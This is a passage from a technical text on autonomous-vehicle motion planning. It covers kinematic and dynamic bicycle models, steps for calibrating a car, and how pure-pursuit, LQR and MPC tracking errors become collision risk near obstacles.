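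The nonlinear model was worse than the linear one at 6 m/s², where it should have been best. Aertssen and colleagues had measured its tyre curve on a laboratory machine and assumed the same friction on the road. They also left out flex in the steering. A more detailed model needs more parameters, and one wrong parameter can reduce accuracy by more than the extra detail improves it.

The kinematic model can also be inaccurate at low speed. On a figure-eight at 4 m/s, its root-mean-square sideways error was 0.33 m, enough to matter when a car is backing into a parking space. Both dynamic models had an error of 0.13 m.

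### Limits on sideways acceleration

The most common validity limit for the kinematic bicycle model is a sideways acceleration of 0.5 μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravity. Polack and colleagues derived it in 2017 by simulating a much more detailed car model, with nine degrees of freedom, on curves of constant radius and comparing the steering angle it needed with the angle the kinematic model gave. The limit is 4.9 m/s² on a dry road with μ near 1 and 2.5 m/s² on a wet road with μ at 0.5.

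The 2018 planner by Polack and colleagues applies the lateral acceleration limit of 0.5 μg as a maximum speed of √(0.5 μgR) in a bend of radius R, and as a maximum steering angle at each speed. On a dry road at 5 m/s, the smallest permitted radius is 5.1 m, close to the tightest turn a car can make anyway. At 15 m/s it is 46 m, which takes only about 3.4° of steering with a 2.7 m wheelbase.

The limit on lateral acceleration keeps the planner from choosing bends that the tyres lack the grip to follow, but it doesn't make the prediction accurate. The bend in Lyu and Liu's example, at 3.4 m/s², is well inside the dry-road limit. So is the Leaf's circle at 4 m/s², where the kinematic model was wrong by 1.2 m on average. Polack and colleagues could tolerate such errors because their tracker kept correcting the car's heading.

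Real-car tests by Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, are often cited in favour of the simpler kinematic model. They drove a Hyundai Azera round a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s and compared predictions up to 0.8 s ahead. With calculation steps of 0.1 s, the kinematic model was off by 0.40 m at 0.8 s and the dynamic model by 0.27 m. With steps of 0.2 s, the errors were almost equal, at 0.33 m and 0.31 m.

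The longer step helped the kinematic model because two errors partly cancel. The crude stepping method makes the predicted turn too wide, and leaving out understeer makes it too tight. These errors may not cancel in the same way on a different car or at a different speed.

Kong and colleagues then used the kinematic model in a controller that repeatedly optimises the next 1.6 s of driving. In a right turn at up to 6 m/s, the car stayed within 0.15 m of its path, with a mean error of 0.03 m. On a sine-shaped path 100 m long that swung 4 m to either side, the mean error was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. (They rebuilt the reference from the car's current position at every step, so lag did not count as error.) The peak sideways acceleration on that path is about 1.6 m/s² at the lower speed and 3.6 m/s² at the higher. Even with feedback steering, the kinematic model therefore tracked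 the path poorly at 15 m/s, although the car was still inside the dry-road limit. They give no limit of their own, but suggest capping the planned speed to keep sideways acceleration down.

The dynamic bicycle model also has a limit. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, cite earlier work that considers it valid with linear tyres up to 0.2 g or 0.4 g. They tested it on 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6, predicting 0.02 s ahead at each step. Its error in sideways speed was higher in drives that exceeded 0.5 g than in gentler ones, by 90% with linear tyres and by about 45% with a Magic Formula tyre model. None of their drives peaked between 4.1 and 4.9 m/s² (about 0.42 to 0.5 g), so the error could start to rise anywhere in that range. They did not test the kinematic bicycle model.

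### Computing time and low speed

The dynamic model is harder to simulate than its extra equations suggest. Both slip formulas divide by speed, so they fail as the car comes to a stop, and Aertssen and colleagues had to keep the divisor at 3 m/s or above. The tyre response also becomes very fast at low speed. For Lyu and Liu's car at 3 m/s, the simplest stepping method diverges with steps longer than about 0.05 s, whereas Kong and colleagues ran the kinematic model in 0.2 s steps. Shorter steps add computation to each of the thousands of motions that a sampling-based planner simulates.

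At parking speed there is usually little reason to spend the extra computing time on a dynamic model. *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025) lists kinematic planners for parking below 10 km/h and for a robot slower than 1 m/s. The vehicle in that work used a dynamic model anyway, because computing time was not a constraint.

Another option is to keep the kinematic model and correct it with driving data. Baader, Bergerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for a 195 kg electric race car in *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless*. They fitted a linear correction to the kinematic model's speed and yaw-rate errors in earlier runs. The median error fell from 0.445 to 0.186, compared with 0.244 for an uncorrected dynamic model. However, the largest error, which is the most likely to cause a collision,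 rose from 2.4 to 4.1. Their table has a median above the 75th percentile, which is impossible, so at least one label is wrong. Even so, the corrected kinematic model beats the uncorrected dynamic one in both columns.

### A rule for choosing

The thresholds below are judgements based on the tests above and apply to a passenger car on a dry road. On a slippery road they should shrink in proportion to the friction coefficient μ.

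1. Calculate v²κ for every planned bend, and make the planner slow down wherever it exceeds 0.5 μg. This check is cheap and applies whichever model the planner uses.
2. Before choosing, run the kinematic and dynamic equations side by side on a desktop computer, with the same steering, for the fastest and sharpest bends the car will meet. Follow the same point on the car for as long as the planner looks ahead. If the difference is small compared with the room the planner can spare, use the kinematic model. This will usually be true for parking and for bends below about 1 m/s².
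3. Between about 1 and 4 m/s², use the dynamic bicycle with linear tyres, provided that the planner still finishes on time on the car's own computer. Switch to the kinematic model below about 3 m/s.
4. If the dynamic model is too slow, keep the kinematic one and replace L in its heading equation with L(1 + K_u v²). This costs almost nothing and still works at a standstill. It removes the settled part of the drift, which is 0.56 m in Lyu and Liu's example, but not the part from the late start into the bend.
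5. Above about 4 m/s², use nonlinear tyres only if somebody has measured the friction on the road where the car will drive. Otherwise a lower speed limit is the better choice.

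## Measuring the car: system identification and its substitutes

The kinematic bicycle model needs only the wheelbase. The dynamic bicycle model also needs the car's mass, centre of gravity, yaw inertia and two cornering stiffnesses. With either model, the predictions depend on how the steering, motor and brakes respond to commands. System identification means estimating these parameters and responses from measurements of the car.

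The order of the measurements matters because each step relies on earlier ones. For example, if an engineer fits the tyre model before correcting a steering offset, the fitted tyre parameters will include the effect of the offset.

### The measurements in order

1. Mass and geometry. Aertssen and colleagues put a scale under each wheel of their Leaf. The sum gave the mass, and the rear axle's 44% share put the centre of gravity 44% of the way from the front axle to the rear. They took the yaw inertia from an earlier study of a similar Leaf, a reasonable shortcut because yaw inertia only affects how quickly the car enters or leaves a turn.
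2. Steering gain. They stood the front wheels on turntables, turned the steering wheel in steps of about 45° and fitted a straight line. The Leaf's steering wheel turns 17.3° for each degree at the front wheels.
3. Steering offset. On straight drives they found a constant offset of 2.7° at the steering wheel, or 0.16° at the front wheels. Without a correction, even this small angle would bend a predicted straight line sideways by 1.3 m over 50 m.
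4. Steering delay and lag. The engineer commands a sudden change of angle and records the front wheel. The time before it starts to move is the delay, and the rest of the response gives the time constant τ. All signals need a common clock, since a 50 ms misalignment between two recorders looks just like 50 ms of steering delay.
5. Drive and brakes. *Beyond Planning* (2026) calibrates a car in the CARLA simulator with constant inputs, sudden changes and coasting on a flat road. On separate drives, the calibrated model's position error after 1 s was 0.06 m in uneventful driving, 0.22 m in hard cornering and 0.59 m in low-speed braking. Braking therefore deserves as much care as the tyres, especially where the car has to stop short of something.
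6. Tyre stiffness. This takes steady circles or ordinary cornering, below about 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration.
7. Friction. The car has to corner so hard that the tyre force stops growing with slip angle. Dikici, Ghignone and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute*, drove a 1:10 F1TENTH car at a constant 2 to 3 m/s in a 6.5 m square while increasing the steering angle. A full-size car needs a large closed area, and the result holds only for that surface.

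### Understeer from two circles

Solving the understeer formula for the steering angle gives the angle that a circle of radius R requires:

$$\delta = \frac{L}{R}\left(1 + K_u v^2\right)$$

If the car drives the same circle at two speeds, subtracting one angle from the other leaves

$$K_u = \frac{R\,(\delta_2 - \delta_1)}{L\,(v_2^2 - v_1^2)}$$

Suppose a car with the Leaf's 2.7 m wheelbase and steering gain follows a circle of 23 m radius. The driver must hold the steering wheel at 123° at 5 m/s and at 138° at 9 m/s. These angles are calculated from the Leaf's fitted values, not recorded on a drive. The 15° difference at the steering wheel corresponds to 0.87°, or 0.0151 radians, at the front wheels. K_u is then 23 × 0.0151 / (2.7 × (9² − 5²)) = 0.0023 s²/m².

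Subtracting the two steering readings cancels any constant offset, but a 1° error in only one reading changes K_u by about 7%. An engineer who used only the 5 m/s circle and missed a 2.7° offset would get K_u wrong by about 40%.

The same data provide a check on the steering gain. Extending the line back to zero speed gives a steering wheel angle of 116°, which matches the geometric value of 2.7/23 radians times 17.3. A mismatch would mean that the gain, the offset or the measured radius was wrong. Driving the circle in the other direction gives the offset, which is half the difference between the left and right angles.

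The corrected kinematic model needs only K_u, but finding the front and rear stiffnesses separately also requires the car's sideways speed. Aertssen and colleagues measured this speed with a combined satellite and inertial unit.

Laboratory tyre data are a poor substitute for driving data. Aertssen and colleagues had to multiply the stiffness from their tyre machine by 0.42 at the front and 0.96 at the rear to match the stiffness they had fitted on the road. With the unscaled values, K_u is about −0.0003, which means practically no understeer. Flex in the steering probably explains much of the gap at the front, and a fit to driving data accounts for that flex automatically.

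### Fitting the model to a recording

When no single test isolates a parameter, software searches for the values that best reproduce a recorded drive. The usual method, least squares, minimises

$$\sum_k \left\lVert x_{k+1} - f_p(x_k, u_k; \theta) \right\rVert^2$$

which is the squared model mismatch added up over every step k of the recording, with θ for the list of unknown parameters. For the cornering stiffnesses this reduces to a straight line. Aertssen and colleagues calculated the sideways force at each axle from the measured motion, fitted a line of force against slip angle and took its slope.

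Predicting one step ahead is a weak test of a model, because the car's motion barely changes in 0.02 s and sensor noise can make up much of the error. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, recorded 36 minutes of an expert driving an F1TENTH car and fitted their model to 0.85 s stretches, long enough for small errors to build up.

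Dikici and colleagues found that one-step errors can be misleading. Plain least squares on 30 s of laps had the lowest yaw-rate error of three methods, 0.066 rad/s against about 0.11 for the other two. But the model underestimated the tyre forces, and the car could not complete a lap without leaving the track. The fit gave yaw rate and sideways speed equal weight. Because yaw-rate errors are numerically larger, the fit may have reduced them at the expense of sideways speed, where its error was the largest of the three methods.

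Their own method also needs only 30 s of laps, driven with a pure-pursuit tracker that requires no tyre model. A neural network with 58 parameters learns the errors of the current tyre model. The software adds the network's corrections to the model, simulates a slow steering ramp and fits a new tyre curve to the result. Six rounds of this take 3 s. With the new curve, the car followed its racing line with a mean sideways error of 0.082 m, against 0.092 m with the curve from the steady test in the square. The two curves agree up to slip angles of about 0.13 radians (7°), beyond which the laps contained too little data.

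### Checking the fit on other runs

A validation set should consist of whole runs, because neighbouring samples from one run are nearly identical. It should also include a manoeuvre not used in the fit, and the score should be the position error in metres over the planner's horizon. The last check is a drive under the planner's own commands, which may differ a lot from the test inputs. In *Beyond Planning*, the first drives under a controller revealed four sources of error in an already calibrated model, and a second round of identification followed.

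In recorded drives, the car often turns mostly one way. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (2026) therefore used each identification drive twice, the second time with left and right swapped. Dikici and colleagues did the same. Swapping works only if the steering offset is removed first. Otherwise the original and mirrored data contain opposite offsets, the fit averages them to zero, and the real car still pulls to one side.

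### Results before and after calibration

The clearest test of a single parameter used a warehouse robot that steers like a car. In *Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics*, Mishra, Dhar and colleagues (2026) estimated the robot's steering offset while it drove, then ran it twice more, once with the offset doubled and once with it removed. The table gives the root-mean-square sideways distance from the path.

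| Offset found | Left in | Doubled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41° | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | 0.07 m |
| 1.25° | 0.14 m | 0.20 m | 0.09 m |
| 2.92° | 0.071 m | 0.174 m | 0.059 m |

Removing the offset helped every time. Mishra and colleagues write that the gains were proportional to the offset, but removing the largest offset gave the smallest gain. The robot's position estimate was only accurate to about 10 cm, and there was no external reference, so the centimetre differences are uncertain.

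On the same robot, a tracker could mask a large model mismatch. In one manual drive, the bicycle model strayed 15.3 m from the estimated route without the offset correction and 1.4 m with it.

*LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a mean sideways error of 1.02 m on a full-size race car's fastest lap, always to the same side. It gives a steering offset as one possible cause.

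Czechmanowski and colleagues trained two driving networks in simulation, one with steering and motor lag in the simulated car and one without, and ran both on the real car. The mean lap took 5.77 s with the lag modelled and 6.79 s without. But the network trained without lag strayed outside the track boundary about half as much, so this result supports modelling lag for speed but not for safety.

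The largest improvement is in simulator accuracy. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, tuned 13 parameters of a simulated electric wheelchair until replayed commands moved it like the real one. The yaw error in a turn fell from 0.615 to 0.064 radians (35° to 3.7°). This error is model mismatch, not tracking error, because no tracking controller was running. They tuned on four manoeuvres, including this turn. On a figure-eight they had not used for tuning, the position error fell from 0.85 m to 0.11 m, but the yaw error fell only from 0.19 to 0.12 radians.

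Two details weaken the wheelchair result. The real path was measured with wheel odometry, which adds up wheel rotations and can miss sideways slip. The tuning also multiplied the wheelchair's air drag by more than seven, although drag hardly matters at wheelchair speeds. Amano and Azumi advise treating the tuned values as corrections to the simulator, not as physical measurements. Such values may stop working when the speed or load changes.

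None of these comparisons counts collisions with and without calibration.

### What changes after calibration

Even a perfect calibration describes the car only as it was on the day of the test. Of the later changes, load is the easiest to calculate. If passengers and luggage put 300 kg over the Leaf's rear axle and the tyre stiffness stays the same, K_u drops from 0.0023 to 0.0013. A planner calibrated on the empty car would predict a wider turn than the loaded car makes.

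In *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics* (2019), Williams and colleagues describe several changes that occurred together in tests of AutoRally, a 1:5 scale research car. Mud added more than 10 kg to the 21 kg car. Over a full day of testing, the track dried out and lost grip, the tyres wore down and each battery ran flat.

Friction is the hardest parameter to track, because it can change within metres and gentle driving gives little information about it. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) conclude in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* that static calibration is insufficient for racing.

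### Updating the model while driving

Online adaptation re-estimates the model as new data arrive. Williams and colleagues first tried continuously training a neural network model on the last few seconds of driving. After 100 clockwise laps, the model's prediction error on anticlockwise laps had risen from 0.67 to 0.97, because the new training had overwritten what it had learned about turning the other way. In a simulated test, a controller using this method usually failed after one lap, typically by taking a turn too fast and rolling the car.

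Their remedy mixes artificial examples of the original manoeuvres into each update and blocks any change that would make the model worse at them. With it, the anticlockwise error was 0.53 and the simulated car completed all ten laps. Over the full test day, however, both methods had a running prediction error of about 2.1, compared with about 3.2 without adaptation, so that error alone was not enough to identify the dangerous method.

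Most current methods update a few physical parameters instead. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes controllers that estimate mass, tyre stiffness or friction with recursive least squares or a Kalman filter, both of which update the estimate with each new measurement. Updating such a model on right turns can't erase its fit to left turns, because the same parameters describe both.

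Software that estimates tyre friction while the car is driving can learn the wrong value. When the tyres slide, their force no longer follows the formula used for the estimate, so further updates make the estimate worse. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) therefore requires the software to detect sliding tyres. The paper also cites experiments in which a tracking controller needed the friction coefficient to within about 2% at the grip limit.

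An estimate based on the car's motion also comes only after the car has reached the slippery patch. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing*, estimate the road's friction from camera images. In simulation, starting from this estimate cut the number of rounds needed to fit the tyre model from seven to two. The estimate's typical error was 0.10, far more than 2% of any ordinary friction coefficient, so it can't replace the fit.

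### Learned correction terms

A learned correction keeps the physical model and adds a term, trained on driving data, that predicts the model's error. Dikici and colleagues use such a correction temporarily, then replace it with a tyre curve, which still has a sensible shape where there were no data. When they put soft tyres on a car whose model described hard ones, a one-second update cut the mean sideways error from 0.16 m to 0.11 m.

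Other systems keep correcting the model as the car drives, often with a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each correction is. *MAP2* (2026) adds a Gaussian process to the tracker of a 1:10 car whose tyre parameters come from steady cornering. *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025) tests one on a simulated F1TENTH car with much less grip, larger wheels and faulty steering. The largest sideways error fell from 0.12 m to 0.04 m, and the largest error along the path from 1.16 m to 0.28 m.

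Both corrections act in the tracker, so the planner's collision check still uses the uncorrected model. A sampling-based planner that included the correction would have to evaluate it at every simulated step, and the computation this takes varies widely between models. The neural network of Williams and colleagues needed about 2,700 arithmetic operations per prediction, while the model they used to create artificial examples, which was less prone to forgetting, needed over 141,000.

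A learned correction can also weaken online adaptation. It may compensate for errors that should have changed the stiffness estimate, so the estimate changes too little when the tyres change. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning* addresses this by keeping the correction out of the directions in which a stiffness change would show up.

### Training over many randomised cars

Domain randomisation trains a network on many versions of the model to allow for errors in it. Czechmanowski and colleagues varied the simulated car's parameters at random in each training episode, with a spread of 0, 2, 5 or 10%, and drove 20 laps on the real car with each resulting network. More variation in friction made the car slower but kept it closer to the track. Varying every parameter gave slower laps and larger excursions than varying friction alone. The network had no memory, so it couldn't work out which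 version of the car it was driving and had to drive in a way that suited them all. Czechmanowski and colleagues settled on 2% variation in friction, on top of their careful identification, and concluded that randomisation can't make up for an inaccurate model.

Success rates in simulation are a poor guide to how much randomisation a network needs in training to work on a real car. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a network trained without random disturbances succeeded in 80% of 100 simulated trials and one trained with full randomisation succeeded in 75%, but only the fully randomised one worked on the real car.

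*Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) uses a much wider range, training on 17 vehicle variants with mass, grip and stiffness scaled by factors of 0.7 to 1.5. It holds back a bus and a microcar for testing. Both training and testing take place in the CARLA simulator.

RRT has no network to train, so randomisation can't help it in this way. In DiTree it would change only the proposed motions.

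### Which measurements are feasible

Hassidof and colleagues defended their uncalibrated RRT and DiTree runs by arguing that accurate identification is often infeasible. That depends on the parameter.

| Quantity | What it takes | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | A tape measure | Never |
| Mass, centre of gravity | Four scales | When the load changes |
| Steering gain | Turntables or a slow circle | After changes to the steering |
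| Steering offset | A straight drive | After repairs or reassembly |
| Steering delay and lag | Sudden steering commands | After changes to hardware or software |
| Drive and brake response | A flat road | When the battery, brakes or load change |
| Understeer term | Two steady circles | When the tyres or load change |
| Friction | Driving at the grip limit | Whenever the surface changes |

A small team can measure everything above friction. The main obstacle for a full-size car is space, since a 23 m circle needs an open area about 50 m across. The team can also repeat some of the measurements during normal driving. While their robot was moving, Mishra and colleagues recovered its deliberately misaligned steering to within 0.27°, about the resolution of its steering sensor.

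The objection is fair for friction, because nobody can test the grip of every stretch of road. A planner on public roads therefore has to assume a cautious friction value.

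## How tracking error turns into a collision

A car hits an obstacle when its tracking error towards the obstacle exceeds the clearance at that point on the path. Calibration reduces model mismatch, but the tracker determines how much of the remaining mismatch becomes tracking error. Pure pursuit, the tracker in the DiTree test, leaves a steady error in every bend, which an engineer can calculate before the car moves.

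### Pure pursuit, LQR and model predictive control

Pure pursuit steers towards a goal point on the planned path, a set distance ahead of the car. That distance is the look-ahead. Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, sets out the method, which repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Find the goal point, the first point on the remaining path that is at least the look-ahead l away from the rear axle.
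2. Express it in the car's own coordinates, x metres ahead and y metres to the side.
3. Calculate the curvature of the arc that starts in the direction the car points and passes through the goal point.
4. Convert that curvature to a steering angle with the kinematic bicycle, tan δ = Lκ.

The arc in step 3 belongs to a circle whose centre lies R metres to the side of the rear axle. Every point on it satisfies x² + (y − R)² = R², which gives

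$$\kappa_{\text{cmd}} = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{2y}{x^2+y^2} = \frac{2y}{l^2}$$

The method needs no tyre data. Coulter writes that it was the most robust and reliable of the methods tried on Carnegie Mellon's early NavLab vehicles. It also needs very little computation. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, ran it and two similar trackers on a 1:10 car, where each command took less than 0.5 ms on average to compute.

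A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear model of how the car's sideways and heading errors respond to steering. The software calculates the feedback gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared steering effort, then multiplies the measured errors by those gains to set the steering. This takes little computing, but the method doesn't account for the car's limits, so it can command steering that the car can't deliver.

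Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict the car's motion over the next second or two, searches for the commands that give the smallest predicted error within the steering limits, applies the first command and repeats the process. The full-size race car in *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* predicted 1.6 s ahead and needed 5.8 ms per cycle. It ran pure pursuit as a backup in case the optimisation failed.

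Nonlinear MPC can be too slow on a small car's computer. In *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024), it reached at most 10 cycles a second, and only by taking all the computing power needed to estimate the car's position. The car couldn't complete laps. Saeed and colleagues cite another F1TENTH comparison in which pure pursuit beat MPC on the real car because of computing delay, although simulation had ranked them differently. Snider (2009), in *Automatic Steering Methods for Autonomous Automobile Path Tracking*, compared a range of trackers and concluded that none works well in every application.

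### Why pure pursuit runs wide

Pure pursuit, in step 4, assumes that the tyres don't slip, but on a real car they do, which causes two errors. First, the car understeers, so it follows a curvature of only κ_cmd / (1 + K_u v²). Second, the rear tyres need a slip angle α_r to produce their share of the cornering force, so the car points slightly further into the bend than the direction in which its rear axle is travelling.

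Suppose the car has settled into a long bend of curvature κ, with its rear axle a distance e outside the path. Over the look-ahead the path curves inward by κl²/2, so the goal point lies e + κl²/2 to the inside of the rear axle's direction of travel. But the tracker measures y from the direction the car points, and that direction is turned towards the goal point by α_r. This makes y smaller by lα_r:

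$$y = e + \frac{\kappa l^2}{2} - l\,\alpha_r, \qquad \kappa_{\text{cmd}} = \frac{2y}{l^2} = \kappa + \frac{2(e - l\,\alpha_r)}{l^2}$$

To stay in the bend, the understeering car needs a command of κ(1 + K_u v²). Setting the two equal gives the steady offset:

$$e = \frac{K_u v^2 \kappa\, l^2}{2} + l\,\alpha_r$$

Pure pursuit steers more only when the goal point moves further to the side. The car therefore drifts outward until its offset from the path produces the extra steering it needs, and then stays at that offset.

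Lyu and Liu's 1,500 kg example car has a K_u of 0.00077 s²/m². At 15 m/s on a curvature of 0.015 per metre, its rear tyres carry a lateral force of 2,250 N, which requires a slip angle of 0.028 radians (1.6°). With a look-ahead of 10 m, the understeer term is 0.13 m and the rear slip term is 0.28 m, so the car runs 0.41 m wide. Without steering feedback, it drifted 1.04 m in 1.5 s in the same bend. The tracker therefore removes more than half of the drift, but the remaining error lasts until the bend ends.

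With the values Aertssen and colleagues fitted to their Nissan Leaf, the offset is about 0.6 m, mostly from understeer.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The angles are small. This costs almost nothing here, since the exact geometry also gives 0.41 m.
- The tyres are linear and the speed is constant. Near the grip limit the offset is larger.
- The bend is long enough for the car to settle.
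- The look-ahead starts at the rear axle. Some software measures it from the middle of the car, which changes the second term.
- The steering has no constant offset. The Leaf's 0.16° error would move the car another 5 cm sideways, on straights as well as in bends.

For a given car and look-ahead, both terms are proportional to sideways acceleration. The example car runs wide by 0.12 m for every 1 m/s². The look-ahead matters more. In the same bend, the offset is 0.17 m with a look-ahead of 5 m and 0.71 m with one of 15 m.

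The offset applies to the rear axle, but any part of the car's body can hit an obstacle. Because the car points 1.6° into the bend, its outer front corner, 3.6 m ahead of the axle, is only 0.31 m further out than planned, while its outer rear corner, 0.9 m behind the axle, is 0.44 m further out. The rear corner would therefore hit a wall on the outside of the bend first.

### Correcting the offset

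Using L(1 + K_u v²) instead of L in step 4 removes the understeer term and leaves only the 0.28 m from rear slip. Campbell (2007), in *Steering Control of an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, already used a dynamic model to convert pure pursuit's curvature into a steering angle.

Removing the rear slip term requires predicting the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Kapania and Gerdes (2015), in *Design of a Feedback-Feedforward Steering Controller for Accurate Path Tracking*, tested this on an Audi TTS at a race track. Their basic tracker combined a look-ahead correction with a steering command that already allowed for understeer, so the remaining offset came mainly from slip. With this tracker, the car stayed within about 0.5 m of its path over three laps, more often on the outside of the turns. When the tracker also allowed for the predicted slip, the error generally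 stayed within 10 to 15 cm.

Measuring the slip and feeding it back directly works less well. In a constant turn at 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the Audi followed its path more closely with this feedback than without it. At 9 m/s², the car spun with the feedback on. Its direction of travel still matched the path while its body rotated, so the tracker detected no error. The basic tracker stayed stable in the same turn.

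*Model- and Acceleration-based Pursuit Controller for High-Performance Autonomous Racing* (2022) replaces step 4 with a steering angle from a tyre model. On scaled race cars at speeds up to 11 m/s, this cut the sideways error about fourfold, to 0.055 m. All these corrections depend on tyre parameters, so an error in system identification brings back part of the offset.

### Bend entries, bend exits and delay

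Tracking error is usually largest where the curvature changes. Pure pursuit starts turning the car when the goal point enters the bend, one look-ahead distance before the car does, so the car first cuts slightly inside. It also straightens the car early at the end of the bend, while the car is still running wide.

If the tyres are assumed to respond instantly, the same equations can be solved for a bend that starts and stops abruptly. The example car cuts inside the path by 0.09 m on entry and reaches its largest deviation, 0.50 m to the outside, about 3 m after the path straightens. A wall just past the exit of a bend therefore needs more clearance than one halfway round.

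Delay adds to this. If the steering responds 0.2 s late at the start of the same bend, the car's heading falls behind by 15 × 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.045 radians (2.6°). Until the tracker corrects the heading, the car moves another 0.45 m sideways for every 10 m it travels. Real delays can be longer. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) simulates a car with 0.27 s of delay from computing and data transmission, plus slow steering. At its test speed of 11.1 m/s, the car travels 3 m before a correction begins.

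With enough delay, pure pursuit becomes unstable. For a kinematic bicycle on a straight road, small errors obey

$$\ddot{e}(t) = -\frac{2v}{l}\,\dot{e}(t-\tau_d) - \frac{2v^2}{l^2}\,e(t-\tau_d)$$

where τ_d is the delay. The oscillations grow once τ_d exceeds about 0.52 l/v, roughly half the time the car takes to cover the look-ahead. At 15 m/s the limit is 0.35 s for a 10 m look-ahead and 0.17 s for 5 m. A gradual steering lag also uses up some of this allowance, though less than a pure delay of the same length.

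The look-ahead is therefore a compromise, because shortening it reduces the steady offset but makes the car less tolerant of delay. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes how the car oscillates on straights when the look-ahead is too short and runs wide in tight corners when it is too long.

Delay can also destabilise more advanced trackers. In *Drifting in the Future* (2026), a real car drifting round a 10 m circle swung back and forth with growing amplitude until it spun, because the steering and engine responded with different delays. The oscillation stopped once the controller used a prediction of the car's state at the moment its command would take effect. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) found in truck simulations that the lag between steering and turning grows with speed but hardly changes with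 payload. Its controller compensates with a filter that sends the steering command slightly early.

### Limits on steering and grip

A tracker can correct an error only if the car has steering and grip to spare. For parking, a typical planner allows the front wheels to turn up to 0.75 radians (43°) each way at 0.5 radians per second. Turning them from full left to full right then takes 3 s, during which a car moving at 1 m/s travels 3 m. If the real steering is 20% slower, the turn takes 3.75 s and the car travels 0.75 m further before its wheels reach the planned angle.

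Tyre grip sets a harder limit. When Kapania and Gerdes raised the Audi's peak acceleration to 0.95 g, the tracking error exceeded 0.5 m at several points. In one left-hand turn, the car needed more force from its front tyres than the road could provide, and it ran far to the outside. Steering more adds no force once the tyres are at their limit, so the car can only slow down or plan a gentler bend.

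### From an error distribution to a collision rate

Suppose an engineer drives a car past the same obstacle many times and records the largest error towards it on each run. If these peaks follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability of a collision at clearance c is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of values that fall below a given number of standard deviations. Here are two imaginary cars:

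| Clearance | Peak error 0.20 ± 0.10 m | Peak error 0.25 ± 0.02 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 m | 2.3% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.1% | practically 0 |

The second car has the larger average error but collides far less often, because its error hardly varies. The first car's collision rate falls more than a hundredfold when the clearance grows by 20 cm. The risk of collision also adds up over a route, and twenty independent obstacles at 0.5 m of clearance would give a 2.7% chance of at least one collision.

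The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that tracking error is normally distributed. If one run in a hundred includes an oscillation that carries the car a metre off its path, the collision rate at 0.5 m of clearance is about 1.1%, not 0.1%. A few dozen runs would probably miss such an event, so the measured mean and standard deviation would not reflect it.

Published tracking errors are usually averages over a whole run, and the peak is much higher. Saeed and colleagues ran their three trackers through a cardboard corridor with a median free width of 0.67 m, five times with each of two planners. On the real car, the average peak was 2.0 to 2.7 times the root-mean-square error. The worst combination of tracker and planner had a root-mean-square error of 0.14 m and an average peak of 0.33 m, but in one run the car strayed 0.55 m. In a Formula Student simulation, *The Autonomous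 Software Stack of the FRED-003C* (2025) reports a tracking error of 0.37 m with a peak of 1.05 m for pure pursuit, and 0.075 m with a peak of 0.24 m for Stanley, a tracker that steers by the nearest point on the path.

An average also doesn't show where the error occurs. Shortest paths tend to pass close to the obstacle on the inside of a corner. Running wide there moves the car away from the obstacle, but cutting in on entry moves the car towards it.

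The direction of the error also matters. In *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing*, the race car stayed to the left of its path for the whole of its fastest lap, by 1.02 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38 m and a peak of 1.6 m. It would need a lot of clearance from a wall on the left and almost none from one on the right. Most of this error is a constant bias, which calibration or better tuning could reduce. Without the bias, the peak would have been well under a metre, so separating the bias from the scatter shows how much of the error to correct and how much clearance to leave for the rest. The error also grew roughly in proportion to speed, so measurements from slow practice laps would have understated it.

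### Lateness and heading

The nearest-point distance ignores timing. Suppose a car plans to cover 48 m in 6 s, which would take it clear of a crossing half a second before a cyclist arrives. If it drives at 7.2 m/s instead of the planned 8 m/s, it clears the crossing after 6.7 s, and the cyclist reaches it while the car is still there. The nearest-point distance could be zero throughout, even though the car is 4.8 m behind its planned position after 6 s.

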